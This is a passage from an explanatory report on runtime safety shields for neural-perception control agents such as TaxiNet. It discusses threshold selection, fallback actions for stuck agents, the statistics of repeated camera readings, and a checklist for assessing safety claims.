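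Bounds calibrated on whole runs can be much closer to the observed rates, as in the earlier tests on Mountain Car and the racing car. But those bounds cover only perception errors, so a safety claim also requires an analysis of how the system moves.

### Choosing the threshold

A stricter threshold usually leads to fewer failures and more stops, so the best choice depends on how bad a stop is compared with a failure. In the worst-case TaxiNet runs, raising β from 0.85 to 0.95 reduced failures from 35 to 27 per cent and increased stops from 9.5 to 34.5 per cent. That is 25 more stops for every eight failures prevented, so the stricter setting is better if a stop is less than about a third as bad as a failure. For an aircraft that can wait on the taxiway, a stop is probably far less bad than that.

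Sometimes a stricter threshold barely reduces failures. With random models, raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 for the single-belief shield reduced failures from 36 to 35.5 per cent but increased stops from 1 to 15.5 per cent. The designer should therefore plot all three outcomes over a range of thresholds before choosing one.

Scarbro and Mangal also varied the confidence level of the intervals and found that it mattered less than β. The designer should set this level first, since it determines the confidence of the final claim. The final figures should come from new runs with the chosen setting, not from the runs used to choose β.

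If the required claim leads to a β at which the agent hardly moves, the designer can calibrate on whole runs or use model checking to get a less pessimistic figure. If neither is enough, the remedy is a better network or another sensor.

### What a stuck agent should do

Scarbro and colleagues' model ends the run as soon as the agent gets stuck. A real aircraft would still be moving at that point, and it could brake, hand over to a pilot, go straight or take another image.

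Suppose an aircraft is 6 metres to the left of the centreline, points 10 degrees outwards and rolls at 5 metres per second. If it brakes at 1 metre per second squared, it travels another 12.5 metres and drifts 2.2 metres to the left, past the 8-metre limit. If it keeps rolling for three seconds while a pilot takes over, it drifts 2.6 metres before the pilot acts. Stopping and handing over are therefore safe only if the shield triggers them early enough. Going straight may be even worse, since it carried a risk of up to 23 per cent in the earlier frame where glare hid the heading.

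Taking another image helps if the problem is brief. Păsăreanu and colleagues modelled a guard that checks whether each image satisfies rules extracted from the network. If an image fails, the system reads the camera again, and after a set number of failures in a row it aborts or enters a safe mode. In their data, 82.1 per cent of images passed. If the results are independent, three failures in a row occur in 0.6 per cent of decisions, so about 11 per cent of 20-step runs would end in an abort. With a limit of five failures, only 0.4 per cent would. But if the cause is lasting glare, the later images will probably fail too.

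Repeated readings can also undermine the shield. Suppose each prediction set has a 5 per cent chance of missing the true state, and the agent keeps taking images until the shield allows some action. Over five independent images, the chance of at least one miss is 23 per cent, and the agent may act on an image that produced a miss. The designer can count every reading as a separate step in the safety calculation, or keep an action blocked if any recent set ruled it out.

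A human operator needs enough time and a usable view. Low sun that dazzles the camera may also dazzle the pilot, so the designer cannot assume that the camera and the pilot fail independently.

The fallback needs its own safety argument because agents get stuck near the edge, where few actions are safe, and in conditions where the network's uncertainty is high. A braking test from the centreline in good light would miss both situations. The designer should start the fallback tests from the states in which the shield stopped the agent, and continue each test until the aircraft is at rest or a person has control.

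### A checklist for judging a safety claim

1. Identify what the claim covers: a single prediction set, a single action or a whole run. For a run, look for its length and starting conditions.
2. Find out how the designer combined the steps. Adding needs a valid bound for each step, and multiplying needs one that still holds after all earlier steps have gone well.
3. Check whether the stated probability is an average over calibration sets or holds with a stated confidence for the set in hand.
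4. Count the independent images or runs behind the error rates, especially for the states where a misreading is most dangerous.
5. Confirm that the calibration data suit the final policy and shield, and look for a test on new data from the place of use.
6. Ask for the rates of failure, getting stuck and completion together, with their margins of error, from runs that played no part in choosing the settings.
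7. Look for tests with unfavourable observation models and with errors that last for many frames.
8. Follow the stuck runs to their end, and check that the total risk includes failures of the fallback.
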